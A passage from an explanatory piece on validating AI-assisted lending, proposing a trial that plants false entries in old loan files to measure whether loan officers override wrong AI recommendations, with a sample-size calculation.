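But traditional validation is less effective at checking the parts that staged reasoning adds. Comparing predicted defaults with actual ones won't reveal the income mistake, because the software refused the applicants affected by the mistake. The current American guidance on model risk also leaves out language models. Validating a model doesn't show how the officer uses it, either. Lu told ASU News that errors can come from the model, the person or the way they interact, and that banks therefore need rules for overriding the model and regular reviews of the overrides.

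A validation team could also test loan officers by planting errors in old files. This would be more realistic than a written case is for a doctor, because many loan officers already work from files. Suppose an officer reviews 200 old files over several weeks, and ten contain a false entry that leads the AI to the wrong recommendation. At one file in 20, the errors should be rare enough that she doesn't become too suspicious. She first answers from the documents alone and gets nine of those ten right.

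The earlier calculation called for 326 relevant decisions per arm to detect a rise in resistance from 65% to 75%. With nine relevant decisions per officer and the same invented value of 0.1 for how alike one person's decisions are, the trial needs

$$\frac{326 \times (1 + 8 \times 0.1)}{9} \approx 65$$

officers in each arm, compared with more than 300 doctors in a trial that relied on natural errors. One large bank could run it, and since the files are old, nobody would be refused a loan because of a planted mistake.
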